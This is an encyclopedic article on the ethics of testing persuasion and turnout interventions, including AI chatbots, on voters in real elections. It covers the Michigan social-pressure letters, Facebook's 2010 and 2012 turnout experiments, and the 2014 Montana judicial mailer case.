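# The ethics of testing AI systems on voters in real elections

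## What counts as a live experiment in an election

A live experiment in an election is a randomized test on real voters during a real contest. The experimenter randomly chooses which voters get a letter, text message or chatbot, then compares their behaviour with that of voters who don't get it. Political scientists have run such tests for decades, often with charities or campaigns, and technology companies run them on their own users. AI systems are the newest subject of these tests. Some are persuasive systems, which their operators have set to move people towards a candidate, party or policy. Others are civic tools, such as voter guides and turnout reminders, whose makers want to inform or mobilize voters without favouring a side.

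These tests are contentious partly because participants often do not know they are taking part. An election also binds everyone, so a test that influences enough voters changes who governs people who were never in it. Facebook's turnout experiments of 2010 and 2012 and a mailer that academics sent to Montana voters in 2014 have shaped much of the argument.

### Why researchers assign by chance

In a hypothetical town with 10,000 registered voters, a charity posts a reminder to 5,000 of them, chosen at random, before the November election. Of the people who get the reminder (the *treatment group*), 2,800 vote, or 56%. Of the 5,000 who don't (the *control group*), 2,700 vote, or 54%. Both groups have the same governor's race, weather and advertising, so the reminder raised turnout in the treatment group by about two percentage points, or 100 votes. Comparing November's 5,500 voters with the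 3,000 who voted in a local election that spring would greatly exaggerate the effect, because the spring election had no governor's race and most of the 2,500 extra people would have voted in November without the reminder.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the charity had written only to people who asked for a reminder, it would have compared keen citizens with indifferent ones. Randomly assigned groups still differ somewhat by chance. With 5,000 people in each group, chance alone typically produces a gap of about one percentage point, so a gap of two points is only just convincing. To halve that error, the charity would need groups four times as large. Researchers who want to detect small effects therefore have a reason to run large experiments, and their size is a good part of what worries critics.

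### From Chicago to Michigan

In the autumn of 1924, American parties, women's clubs, bankers and more than two million Boy Scouts urged citizens to vote, but nobody could tell whether this had helped. Harold Gosnell, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tried to find out on a small scale, and described the experiment in *Getting Out the Vote* (1927). His interviewers canvassed about 6,000 adult citizens in twelve Chicago districts. He divided each district along clear lines and mailed notices about registration and voting to only one part. One notice carried a cartoon about "slackers". Nothing on the cards identified the sender, and the cartoon's envelope had a decoy return address.

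In the presidential election, 68.9% of the people who got notices voted, compared with 59.5% of the control group. In the city council election the following February, the figures were 40.6% and 30.0%. The comparison suggests that the notices raised turnout by about nine points in the first election and nearly eleven in the second, even though turnout among people who got them fell by 28 points between the two. It is uncertain whether Gosnell assigned people to the groups at random, and *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, a later review, leaves the question open. In his own account, he divided the groups by lines on a map, then checked that they matched in sex, birthplace, rent and schooling.

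The modern wave of live election experiments began in the late 1990s. In New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green of Yale University compared ways of asking people to vote and found that personal, unhurried appeals did far better than mechanical ones, while the wording hardly mattered. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) later reported a case in which wording mattered a great deal.

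The experiment covered 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary. Just under 100,000 households got no letter. Four groups of about 20,000 households each got a different letter eleven days before the vote. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty, and three added some degree of surveillance.

| Letter | What it added | Turnout | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
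| None (control group) | – | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | Nothing further | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | "YOU ARE BEING STUDIED!" | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | The household's own voting record | 34.5% | 4.9 points |
| Neighbors | The neighbours' voting records as well | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The Self and Neighbors letters also promised an updated chart after the election. The Neighbors letter raised turnout by eight points, about as much as a visit from a canvasser, and at $1.93 per extra vote it cost about a tenth as much. Many recipients called the number on the letter to demand removal from the mailing list. Gerber and colleagues said they did not advocate shaming but expected campaigns to adopt it because it was so cheap.

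This primary was quiet, with no contest for governor in either party and only one congressional race likely to decide who would hold a seat. The researchers excluded households whose members would all probably vote in the Democratic primary, because it offered them so little to decide. The letters had no partisan content, but they went to a sample that leaned towards the Republican primary, and the two strongest versions alone produced nearly 5,000 additional votes.

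### Consent, review and the Belmont principles

None of the households in Michigan had agreed to take part. Political scientists have generally run field experiments without asking subjects for consent since the 1920s, according to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, a comparison of practices across several sciences. This custom is hard to reconcile with the ethics of other research on people.

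In the United States those ethics rest largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated. The full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, a page of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The commission set out three principles:

- *Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of making their own choices, and protecting those who are less able to.
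- *Beneficence* means avoiding harm, and making the likely benefits as large and the likely harms as small as possible.
- *Justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not pick subjects because they are easy to reach or to manipulate.

Respect for persons requires informed consent, which means that people agree to take part knowing that it is research and what it involves. The commission said that people must be told the relevant facts (information), understand them (comprehension) and be free to refuse (voluntariness). It allowed researchers to withhold some facts only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did, why, and what was untrue.

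A review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that checks research plans before a study starts. If the board finds that a study poses *minimal risk*, meaning harm no more likely or severe than people face in daily life, the review is easier and the study can sometimes go ahead without participants' consent. An unwanted political letter is an ordinary nuisance, which helps explain how election experiments have passed review.

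It is unclear how well these principles fit elections. In a footnote to the Belmont Report, the commission declined to make policy on social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. The commission did count risks to society at large, but it gave special weight to risks to the immediate subject. In an election, an experiment can put others at greater risk than its subjects. The person who opens the letter loses a minute, while any larger harm falls on a candidate or a district. McDermott and Hatemi (2020), in *Ethics in Field Experimentation*, therefore proposed a further principle, respect for wider communities, to protect people far outside the study.

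### Five activities that share a name

Arguments about "experimenting on voters" often go wrong because the phrase covers several activities. These activities differ in whether people know about the test and whether the message would have gone out without it.

In a *survey experiment*, researchers recruit people who agree to take part and randomly assign them a message or a conversation inside a questionnaire. Researchers can do this during a campaign. In the 2024 US presidential race, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support moved by two or three points on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This is only partly a live experiment, because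 the conversation happens inside a study and the main outcome is a questionnaire answer. But about a third of the shift remained a month later, so the effect of a conversation in October can last until election day.

In a *field experiment with consent*, volunteers agree to the study but encounter the intervention in their ordinary lives rather than in a questionnaire, and the researchers measure what they go on to do. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came close in *BallotBot*. Around election day in 2024, they randomly gave California voters either a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide or a conventional digital guide, and asked them to answer questions about the measures on their ballot. They rightly call it a survey experiment, since turnout was self-reported and the researchers supplied the questions. It would have been a field experiment with consent if the volunteers had kept the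 chatbot on their phones for the whole campaign, using it when they liked, and the researchers had checked the public record of who voted.

The Chicago and Michigan mailings were *field experiments without consent*. Researchers say they don't tell people about such studies because people who know they are being watched may behave differently. The Michigan data support this, since the letter that announced the study raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points more than the plain appeal to civic duty. Northeastern University (2026) reported that researchers used text messages in a national field experiment during the 2018 midterm elections. In an AI version, researchers could text a random half of a county's voters, have a language model answer any replies, and later check who voted.

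A *partner experiment* starts with something that a campaign, charity or company would have sent out anyway. Suppose a party plans to offer a chatbot to 200,000 supporters, and a political scientist persuades it to leave out 20,000 of them at random. The researcher is responsible for the random assignment but not for the chatbot. Tara Slough, a political scientist at New York University, argues in *Making a Difference* (2024) that random assignment also raises ethical concerns, because it can shift messages away from the districts where the partner would have used them. She therefore argues that the experiment should be compared with what the partner would otherwise have done. The partner may also be a partner in name only. An essay in The American Prospect (2011) raises the question of whether the partner is really autonomous or is just the researcher "wearing a different hat", and whether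 it has any legitimate business doing what it does.

In a *product test*, or A/B test, a company compares two versions of its service on its users. The company may only want to improve its product and have no plans to publish the results. For example, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses to voters' questions, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. A company that wanted to improve on this could show the official link prominently to half its users and count how many followed it. Few people would object to the link, but if it leads more people to vote and the company's users favor one side, the test adds more votes to that side than to the other.

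Kinds of live experiment can overlap. Facebook's turnout experiments were both a company's test of its own service and published social science. An activity's label is also less decisive than one might hope, because voters experience an unannounced chatbot the same way whether a professor, a party or a company is running the comparison.

### What AI adds

A review board could read all four Michigan letters in a few minutes and know, apart from the names and voting records, what every household would receive. It could not approve a chatbot's conversations in advance, because the chatbot replies to each voter differently. Instructions only partly control what it says. Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, then checked thousands of their statements. Most were accurate, but some were not, and errors were more frequent when the models argued for right-leaning candidates. Two-way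 conversation may also persuade voters more than advertising does. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, though that figure is not directly comparable to effects measured in points on a scale of support.

Chatbots also differ from traditional methods in cost, though the difference is easy to overstate. Sending one more automated message costs very little, but persuading one more voter costs more because it requires finding people who are willing to talk. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* (Hedrih, 2026) reports one research team's estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same team found that traditional methods still scaled better.

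These systems also change while people are using them. A developer can replace the underlying model in the middle of a campaign, and a party can rewrite its chatbot's instructions every week based on which replies worked. In a second study that Vargiu and Nai discuss, fine-tuning models for persuasion made them up to 50% more effective. Researchers may therefore learn little from a September experiment about the system that voters use in late October. A campaign that keeps adjusting its chatbot in response to results is continually experimenting on voters, even if it doesn't call this an experiment.

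The largest change may be in how many voters an experiment can reach. Gerber and colleagues had to print and mail about 80,000 letters. The owner of a popular AI service can change what every user sees in a single afternoon, and those users could eventually include most of an electorate as such services spread. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. That share is well short of a majority but far larger than the margin in a close race.

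People who accept all of this still fall roughly into four camps on what may be done. The first defends live testing because campaigns will use these tools on voters anyway, and it is better that somebody measure the effects and publish them. The second holds that nobody should be a research subject without agreeing to it, however mild the message. The third holds that outsiders, whether academics or companies, should not experiment on a community while it chooses its government. The fourth would allow a test if its design leaves practically no chance of changing who wins.

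## The Facebook voter turnout experiments of 2010 and 2012

Facebook already reminded users to vote when, in 2010, it let political scientists turn the reminder into an experiment. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* traces the plan to a conference that year where James Fowler, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Cameron Marlow, a sociologist at Facebook, both spoke. The experiment included every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November, the day of the congressional elections. Fowler's team and Facebook ran another during the 2012 presidential election. If the published estimates are right, each message brought roughly 300,000 extra people to the polls.

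### The 2010 experiment

In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), Bond, Fariss and colleagues described how Facebook randomly assigned users to three groups. About 98% got a *social message*, a box at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote. The box had a link to local polling places, a button reading "I Voted", a count of the users who had clicked it, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had. About 1% got an *informational message*, the same box without the friends' pictures. The control group got no box.

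| Group | Users | Clicked "I Voted" | Turnout compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social message | 60,055,176 | 20.04% | +0.39 points |
| Informational message | 611,044 | 17.96% | 0.00 points |
| Control | 613,096 | – | – |

The groups were so unequal because Facebook wanted as many people as possible to see the full message. It would probably have shown everyone a reminder even without the experiment, so the random assignment withheld the message from a few users rather than giving it to many.

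A click on "I Voted" doesn't prove that a user voted. *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*, a university press release (Kiderra, 2012), reports that about 4% of the people who said they had voted had not. The researchers therefore used public voter files from 13 states, which record who voted but not for whom. Facebook asked them not to link individual users to the files, so they matched groups instead, as *Yahtzee* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2013) describes. They sorted the people in each voter file into random groups of about five, using a scrambled code made from each person's name and birth date, and passed on only the number of voters in each group. Facebook sorted its users with the same code, so anyone on both lists landed in the same group.

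One round reveals little about a person because the group also contains about four strangers. But over dozens of rounds with new groups, a voter's groups contain more voters on average than a non-voter's. The method classified people correctly about 95% of the time. Kiderra wrote that it prevented Facebook from knowing who had voted, which is true only in the sense that Facebook could not be certain.

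The researchers matched 6.3 million users in this way. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who got the social message than in the control group, while the informational message made no measurable difference. The increase therefore seems to have come from showing users their friends' faces.

### From 0.39 points to 340,000 votes

A gain of 0.39 points is about four extra voters for every thousand people who got the message. The Neighbors letter in Michigan had an effect twenty times as large. The Facebook figure is also imprecise, because only about 63,000 of the matched users would have been in the control group. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between 0.06 and 0.72 points.

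To convert the 0.39-point effect into votes, the researchers multiplied it by the 6.2 million matched users who got the social message, which gives about 24,000. The 13 states had only about 40% of the country's registered voters, so they scaled the figure up to 60,000. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Social influence and political mobilization* and note that it assumes no effect on voters whose records they couldn't match. National Geographic instead applied the 0.39 points to all 61 million users and got 238,000, which assumes that people with no matching voter record responded just as much. Allowing for chance, even the more cautious estimate of 60,000 could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000.

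Most of the published total of 340,000 votes comes from *spillover*, the effect of a treatment on untreated people through those who were treated. Bond and colleagues compared the friends of users who got the social message with the friends of users in the control group. They counted as close friends the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site, about ten per user. Each close friend who got the social message raised a user's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. To see what effects chance alone could produce, the researchers randomly shuffled the messages on a computer while leaving the friendships in place. In 95% of the shuffles, the effect was between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so the real figure is slightly outside that range. Added up over all close friends, it comes to about 280,000 votes. The total of 340,000 is just under 0.4% of everyone who voted.

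The spillover estimate is less certain than the direct one. Bond and colleagues called their cut-off for close friends arbitrary and found no sign that other friends affected voting. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told National Geographic that effects this small sounded like zero to him, and that people who search a large dataset for them can find many things that might not replicate. Fowler agreed that the effects were small but pointed out that they came from a single message.

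### The 2012 repeat

In 2012 the researchers separated the *banner* from the *feed stories*, which they had previously combined. The banner, at the top of the page, showed the reminder, the polling-place link, the button and up to four friends who had already reported voting. The feed stories appeared among a user's ordinary posts and mentioned friends who had voted. Facebook assigned 96% of users to get both, 2% only the banner, 1% only the stories and 1% neither. The experiment covered 254 million accounts, more than the country's adult population, although AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), a conference abstract, reports 120 million users.

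Some users in the banner group got a phone notification about election day, which led people to log in who otherwise would not have. If the researchers had compared only users who logged in, the groups would have contained different kinds of people. They therefore compared everyone they could match to a voter file, about 15 million users, a third of whom had not logged in that day.

Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. That 0.17-point gap could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, which makes the comparison more precise, raised the estimate to 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a user's turnout by about another 0.10 points, but the feed stories had no such effect on friends. Using the same method as before, Jones and colleagues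 estimated a total of 270,000 additional votes, 90,000 direct and 180,000 through friends.

The 2012 experiment gives the first one useful but not decisive support. Its direct effect is statistically significant only after the adjustment, and the researchers changed their definition of close friendships from the top fifth to the top tenth. Still, spillover appeared again in a different kind of election, and it was larger than 99% of the shuffled results. The messages probably raised turnout in both years, by at least tens of thousands of votes. The larger totals are only as reliable as the estimates for friends.

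### What the review board approved and what users knew

Fowler's university review board approved the 2010 experiment that July and allowed it to go ahead without users' consent. The Nature article does not mention either decision. Fowler later shared his application with Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who sets out its arguments in *Experiments in Social Media* (2019). Fowler told the board that the study posed minimal risk, that users had already granted Facebook the right to run such studies, and that asking so many people for consent would be extremely costly and might change how they behaved.

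Walsh accepts only the last of these. He thinks Facebook's terms were far too general to count as consent, and that a website can ask for agreement with a single click, as many do for cookies. His most serious objection is that the application named loss of confidentiality as the primary risk, when the chance of changing who won an election should have counted too. A board that considers only the person who sees the reminder will miss this *aggregate outcome risk*.

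Users could see that Facebook was urging them to vote, but not that they were in an experiment. In their application, the researchers promised to inform users afterwards through scientific journals, Facebook's blog and the press. The study got wide coverage, but users who missed it would not have learned that they had taken part. Walsh suggests that the board could have required Facebook to email every participant.

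Jones and colleagues report that the same board approved the 2012 design, but their article does not discuss consent. Facebook disclosed little about this second experiment. In September 2012, Marlow declined to say whether the company would post any turnout message at the coming election, Corbyn reported in *Facebook Experiment Found to Boost U.S. Voter Turnout*. On election day, Facebook announced that it was encouraging people to vote but did not mention a test. Kiderra later wrote in *Poked to Vote*, on a university news site, that anyone who had logged in from the United States had been part of the project.

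Few users are likely to have read that article. The journalist Micah Sifry recounts in Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014) that he spent two years asking Facebook for details and got silence or vague promises. The company finally told him that it had tested different wordings and positions for the button. Some people had not seen it because they were in a control group, and software bugs may have hidden it from millions more. The turnout results came out in 2017, but Walsh was unaware of them when writing in 2019.

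### The news-feed test

Sifry also drew attention to a test in which Facebook moved news stories that friends had shared closer to the top of some users' feeds, without telling them, for about ten weeks before the 2012 election. Sifry put the number of users at 1.9 million. *Social News and Civic Engagement*, by Solomon Messing, the Facebook data scientist who ran the test, gives 1.12 million users with boosted news and 560,000 with an unaltered feed. Users in the boosted group saw about 40% more stories on public affairs in the top three positions.

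In a survey after the election, 70.9% of the boosted group said they had voted, compared with 68.9% of the control group. Sifry reported a rise from 64% to more than 67%, based on a colleague's public lecture. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because only 1% of the people invited responded and nobody checked their answers against voting records. Messing called his findings highly preliminary.

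He also found that people who identified with neither party moved slightly towards Democratic positions on issues such as abortion, gun control and health care, though their feelings about the two presidential candidates did not measurably change. Their feeds contained more stories shared by liberals than by conservatives, which may explain the shift. Facebook had boosted news without regard to party, but this imbalance may have made the boost favour one side.

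Michael Buckley, a Facebook vice president, described this as an "in product" test of how people would use the site if it showed them more news. He said the stories came from 100 leading outlets of varied politics. When Sifry asked about the test, Facebook took down a video of the lecture, saying it wanted to protect Messing's chance to publish. The company had already faced an outcry that June over a study that altered the emotional content of users' feeds.

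### Zittrain's argument about selective mobilization

Facebook said it had chosen users at random in all these tests. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, asked in 2014 what could happen if it chose them by their politics. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, published in The New Republic, he imagines that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prefers one candidate in a close race. Facebook can predict users' politics from what they "like", so Zuckerberg shows the voting reminder only to those who probably agree with him. The reminder contains nothing false or partisan, and the only bias is in who gets it. Zittrain calls this *digital gerrymandering*, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

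Suppose 2.2 million of a state's four million Facebook users favour candidate A and the rest favour candidate B. If only A's supporters get the reminder and it raises their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, A gains about 8,600 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

Zittrain thinks fear of losing outraged users is the main restraint on a company, and that this restraint is weak because users might never notice. Everyone's feed is different, so there is no normal version to compare it with. The people with the most cause to complain are those who got no reminder, and they may not know one existed. Users have also agreed to terms that let the company arrange their feeds as it likes. Brookings' *Facebook, Elections, & Ethics* accepted that the scenario was technically feasible.

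He still opposes a law against it, because American companies have a constitutional right to decide how they present content. He would rather use tax breaks or legal immunities to persuade them to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to users like those of a doctor or lawyer. Such companies would give up personalization that serves their own political aims and might have to keep records of how they used personal data.

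Zittrain presents this as a hypothetical. The 2010 experiment supports his premise that a company can change turnout with a reminder, but it didn't test how well likes identify supporters who need one. Events in 2012 partly support his worry about secrecy. Outsiders did notice that some users had no button, but Facebook took two years to explain why, and outsiders couldn't check the explanation independently.

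### Can a neutral message change who wins?

Defenders of the experiments can reply that the messages were nonpartisan, that Facebook distributed them at random and that they helped more people vote. According to Kiderra's 2012 release, the researchers found no evidence that the messages affected self-described liberals and conservatives differently.

This answers the charge of deliberate bias well, but it doesn't deal with a lopsided user base. If Facebook sends the reminder to all four million in the hypothetical state above, candidate A gains about 8,600 votes and candidate B about 7,000, a net gain of about 1,600 for A. The margin changes by the number of extra votes multiplied by the difference between the two candidates' shares of them.

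Facebook's users differed from the electorate. Mother Jones cites survey evidence that women were ten points more likely than men to use the site, and that young people were almost twice as likely to use it as people over 65. In 2012, voters under 30 favoured Barack Obama over Mitt Romney by 60% to 37%, while Romney won among those over 45, according to figures from The Atlantic cited in Philadelphia Magazine's *Facebook Peer Pressure May Have Doomed the Republicans*. If the estimated 270,000 extra votes had split as the under-30s did, Obama would have gained about 62,000 votes on Romney nationally. The real figure was probably lower, because a reminder on election day does little for people who can't vote. Jones and colleagues noted in *Yahtzee* that young users were harder to find in the voter files, probably because fewer of them had registered.

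Obama won by nearly five million votes, so a shift of that size made no difference to the presidency, but it could matter in a small contest. Walsh points to two seats in the Vermont House of Representatives that Democrats won by a single vote in 2010. If 1,500 people voted in such a district, the full national estimate implies about six extra votes, and the estimate without spillover implies one. If the six votes split four to two for the Democrat, they would turn a one-vote loss into a one-vote win. Even if each of the six voters was equally likely to support either party, the Democrat would do at least that well about a third of the time.

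Nobody knows whether the message decided either of those elections, because nobody can rerun them without it. Walsh suggests that a review board could have required the experimenters to balance the groups demographically. That could reduce a predictable advantage for one party, but it could not remove chance from a race decided by one vote.

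## The Montana election mailer of 2014

In October 2014, three political scientists sent Montana voters a postcard that, unlike Facebook's reminders, named candidates. It showed how liberal or conservative each of the four was, and began to arrive on 22 October, thirteen days before the election. The Montana Commissioner of Political Practices, in *From the Commissioner* (2014), counted more than 100 calls and emails of protest. Only about one recipient in a thousand had complained by then, but nothing else in that election drew nearly as many protests.

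Jonathan Motl, the commissioner who regulates campaigns in Montana, ruled in May 2015 that the mailing had broken state law. His decision, *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth*, draws on the universities' answers to 27 questions and includes a report on the study's ethics by Jeremy Johnson, a political scientist at Carroll College in Montana.

### The postcard and the experiment

The researchers were Adam Bonica and Jonathan Rodden of Stanford University and Kyle Dropp of Dartmouth College. Their postcard was titled "2014 Montana General Election Voter Information Guide" and carried the Great Seal of the State of Montana and the instruction "Take this to the polls!" It covered the races for two seats on the state Supreme Court.

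Montana elects its justices without party labels, but the postcard placed the candidates on a line from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. Mike Wheat, a sitting justice, appeared slightly to the right of Obama, and his challenger, Lawrence VanDyke, slightly to the right of Romney. The researchers based these positions on records of each campaign's donors, not on the candidates' rulings or statements. They stated in small print that the postcard was part of a research project at Stanford and Dartmouth and did not endorse any candidate.

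The experiment studied *roll-off*, in which people vote in the main contests but leave those lower on the ballot blank. About a quarter of voters in Montana's June primary skipped both Supreme Court races, according to *Protecting the Community* (Johnson, 2018), an article based on the commissioner's investigative file. The researchers wanted to know whether more people would vote for a judge if they knew where the candidates stood. Voter files don't show which contests a person voted in, but officials count votes by precinct, a small local area, so the researchers planned to compare precincts that got the postcard with precincts that didn't.

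They chose precincts and voters by a score on which 50 meant no partisan lean and higher numbers meant more Democratic.

| | Democratic-leaning precincts | Republican-leaning precincts |
|---|---|---|
| Precinct's average score | 55 or more | 40 or less |
| Score of the voters chosen | Above 50 | Below 50 |
| Voters sent the postcard | 64,265 | 38,515 |
| Control group | About 58,000 | About 40,000 |

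The design left out precincts in the ideological middle. The postcard went to 102,780 people, about 15% of the state's registered voters. About 374,000 Montanans voted, so the recipients would have made up 27% of voters even if every one had turned out. *More on GlacierGate*, a critical commentary from the Early Voting Information Center, estimated that they could amount to half of the people who voted, which is too high.

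The same researchers sent about 66,000 mailers in New Hampshire and 143,000 in California. Neither state had reported similar complaints when Talking Points Memo's *Profs Bumble Into Big Legal Trouble After Election Experiment Goes Way Wrong* (2014) covered the dispute. Montanans had reasons to be more suspicious, because groups that hid their donors had been mailing attacks on candidates in once-cheap local races since 2008. Some recipients thought such a group was responsible for this mailing, and Motl asked the universities whether the Koch brothers, wealthy conservative donors, had paid for any of it. Both universities said they had not. A Stanford laboratory had paid for it with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, which said it had no control over the laboratory's projects.

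### Why the researchers thought the result was safe

The researchers had considered whether their study might change who won. They picked these races partly because the same candidates had faced each other in the June primary, which both incumbents, Wheat and Jim Rice, had won easily. Based on those margins and earlier judicial elections, they concluded that the study would not change either outcome.

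The researchers also tried to make the extra liberal and conservative votes roughly cancel out. They expected liberals to vote at much lower rates than conservatives in a year without a presidential contest, so they sent liberals nearly 26,000 more postcards.

By October, the June results were a poor guide to the race because conservative groups from outside Montana had begun spending heavily to elect VanDyke. They eventually spent about $1.36 million in a state where advertising is cheap. Local newspapers were covering the fight in September, weeks before the postcards went out. Johnson thought the researchers seemed unaware of it, and said they would have learned of it by reading the Montana press or calling someone in the state.

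Johnson also called the turnout assumptions guesswork. Nobody can know in advance how many liberals and conservatives will vote, and the data used to sort people by party contain errors that may not cancel out.

Even a perfect balance of recipients would not have made the message neutral. Conservative groups were already calling Wheat an Obama "shill", and only about 30% of Montanans approved of the president. The mailer's graph made the same association by placing Wheat near Obama. Jack Tuholske, a Montana lawyer quoted in The Dartmouth's *Political study spurs controversy in Montana* (2014), called this guilt by association. The mailer went to centrists as well as committed partisans, and a centrist in a Democratic precinct might well have turned against Wheat after seeing the graph.

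Both incumbents kept their seats in November. Whether a mailing of this size could have unseated either depends on how large an effect one assumes it had.

### How the study escaped review

In May 2014, Dropp asked Dartmouth's review board to approve a different study. The researchers would send voter guides to people in one New Hampshire congressional district before the September primary, mainly to see how the guides affected moderate and independent voters. The application described the risk to participants as minimal and said hundreds of academics and political officials had done similar studies. It also said the researchers did not plan to tell recipients about the research.

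The board's form included questions about unapproved drugs and dietary supplements. On 28 August, twelve days before the primary, the board's director exempted the study from further review. This was a mistake because the exemption was for research on existing records, and the researchers planned to send people mailers and measure the response.

No board reviewed the Montana study, which differed from the New Hampshire study in almost every important way. It targeted voters with a partisan lean instead of moderates, involved judicial races, took place during a general election, reached more people and used a state seal.

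Two of the three researchers worked at Stanford, but nobody submitted either study to Stanford's board. The universities had no agreement allowing Dartmouth's board to act for both. When the story broke, Stanford said that Dartmouth's board had approved the project. It later told Motl that its own board should have considered the study and that not submitting it was an oversight.

The researchers didn't consult a lawyer either. As Johnson recounts from their emails, the consultant who arranged the mailing asked twice about the disclaimer. On 15 October, she wrote that she didn't know what Montana or California required and assumed that someone who knew had checked the wording. One of the researchers replied within minutes but answered only her other questions. Later that day, a researcher asked for a line saying who had paid for the postcard. A graphic designer had added the seal at a researcher's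 request, and nobody had considered whether that was legal.

### The commissioner's ruling

Linda McCulloch, Montana's secretary of state, whose office keeps the seal, filed the formal complaint. But Motl mainly asked whether the postcard counted as campaigning. Universities, like other corporations, could legally spend any amount on a Montana election if they acted independently of the candidates. If they spent it on *express advocacy*, an appeal to vote for or against a candidate, they had to register as a political committee and disclose the cost. Montana did not then require this for messages about issues.

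In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court gave examples of express advocacy, such as "vote for" and "defeat". The postcard contained no such words, and Motl accepted that it was not express advocacy by that standard. He applied a broader test from *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007). Under this test, a message also counts if it can only reasonably be read as an appeal to vote for or against a specific candidate.

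Motl reasoned that the postcard named an election and its candidates and used well-known party figures to show where the candidates stood, without discussing any issue. Because the researchers had mailed it only to people in strongly Democratic or Republican precincts, he inferred that it was meant to win votes for the more liberal candidate in the Democratic precincts and the more conservative one in the Republican precincts. Montana law has no exemption for academic research, and Motl thought it "incredibly naive" of academics to expect to be treated differently from any other corporation that seeks votes.

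He concluded that the universities and researchers had broken the law by failing to register and disclose their spending, but he dismissed claims that they had coerced voters or misinformed them about election procedures. He referred the use of the seal to a county prosecutor as possible impersonation of a public official.

Both universities rejected the finding. Stanford called the postcard informational and nonpartisan, and its lawyers argued that the card left readers to draw their own conclusions. A Stanford spokeswoman said that the First Amendment protected the project, according to the Associated Press' *Montana*.

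The universities had a reasonable case. The same postcard went to liberals and conservatives, so it is hard to say which candidate it promoted. The researchers said they wanted to get people to vote in a contest they might otherwise skip, and the postcard can plausibly be read that way. California's Fair Political Practices Commission dismissed a matter concerning the researchers' mailer in that state, which Talking Points Memo found was very similar and also carried a state seal. Motl acknowledged the dismissal in a footnote but did not explain why he disagreed. Dan Schnur, a former campaign regulator in California, thought Motl's ruling looked solid, but no court ever tested it.

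KGVO's *Montana GOP Director Says Commissioner Issued Biased Mailer Decision* reports that the director of the Montana Republican Party had accused Motl of bias in his ruling on another mailer, because a law firm that still listed Motl as on sabbatical had given $10,000 to the liberal group involved. Motl said that he had cut all legal ties with the firm and that the two mailers were markedly different, since only one could be said to mimic an official document.

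### The apology and the settlement

The presidents of Stanford and Dartmouth signed a letter of apology on 28 October, six days after the first postcards arrived. They asked voters to ignore the mailer and wrote that "no research study should risk disrupting an election". Stanford paid $51,343 to print the letters and send them by first-class post. The letters arrived before election day, but Montanans could vote by post during the 30 days before it, so some recipients may already have returned their ballots.

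That December, Stanford told Motl that the seal was the main reason it had agreed to apologize. The apology letter had expressed regret for suggesting that the state approved of the mailer, but it did not mention the seal. Johnson took Stanford's answer as a sign that it might not see anything especially wrong with a study designed to influence votes.

The case ended in March 2017. Each university paid $6,799.79, a total of $13,599.58, about a quarter of what the apology had cost. In 2014 Motl had estimated that the experiment cost $80,000 and suggested that sum as a starting point for negotiations. In the settlement, the universities continued to deny breaking the law and said they were paying to avoid litigation. Motl gave them credit for cooperating and for the apology.

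Dartmouth also changed its procedures. It said it would add a lawyer to its social science review board, and it now requires research materials to include the investigator's contact details. Johnson pointed out in Good Authority's *Campaign experiment found to be in violation of Montana law* (2015) that neither university had addressed whether a board should approve a study that could change who wins.

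### Johnson's report

Motl had hired Johnson to examine how the universities reviewed the study. Johnson, who had received the postcard himself, found that the researchers had not followed proper procedure. He spent most of his report arguing that following it would probably have made no difference.

In his view, Dartmouth's board would likely have approved the Montana mailing because it considered only the harm to each recipient. It had not considered that the New Hampshire study might influence an election, and had not objected to withholding information from recipients. Even in hindsight, Dartmouth thought the board's only mistake was not requiring the mailer to include a contact name and a short statement of the study's purpose.

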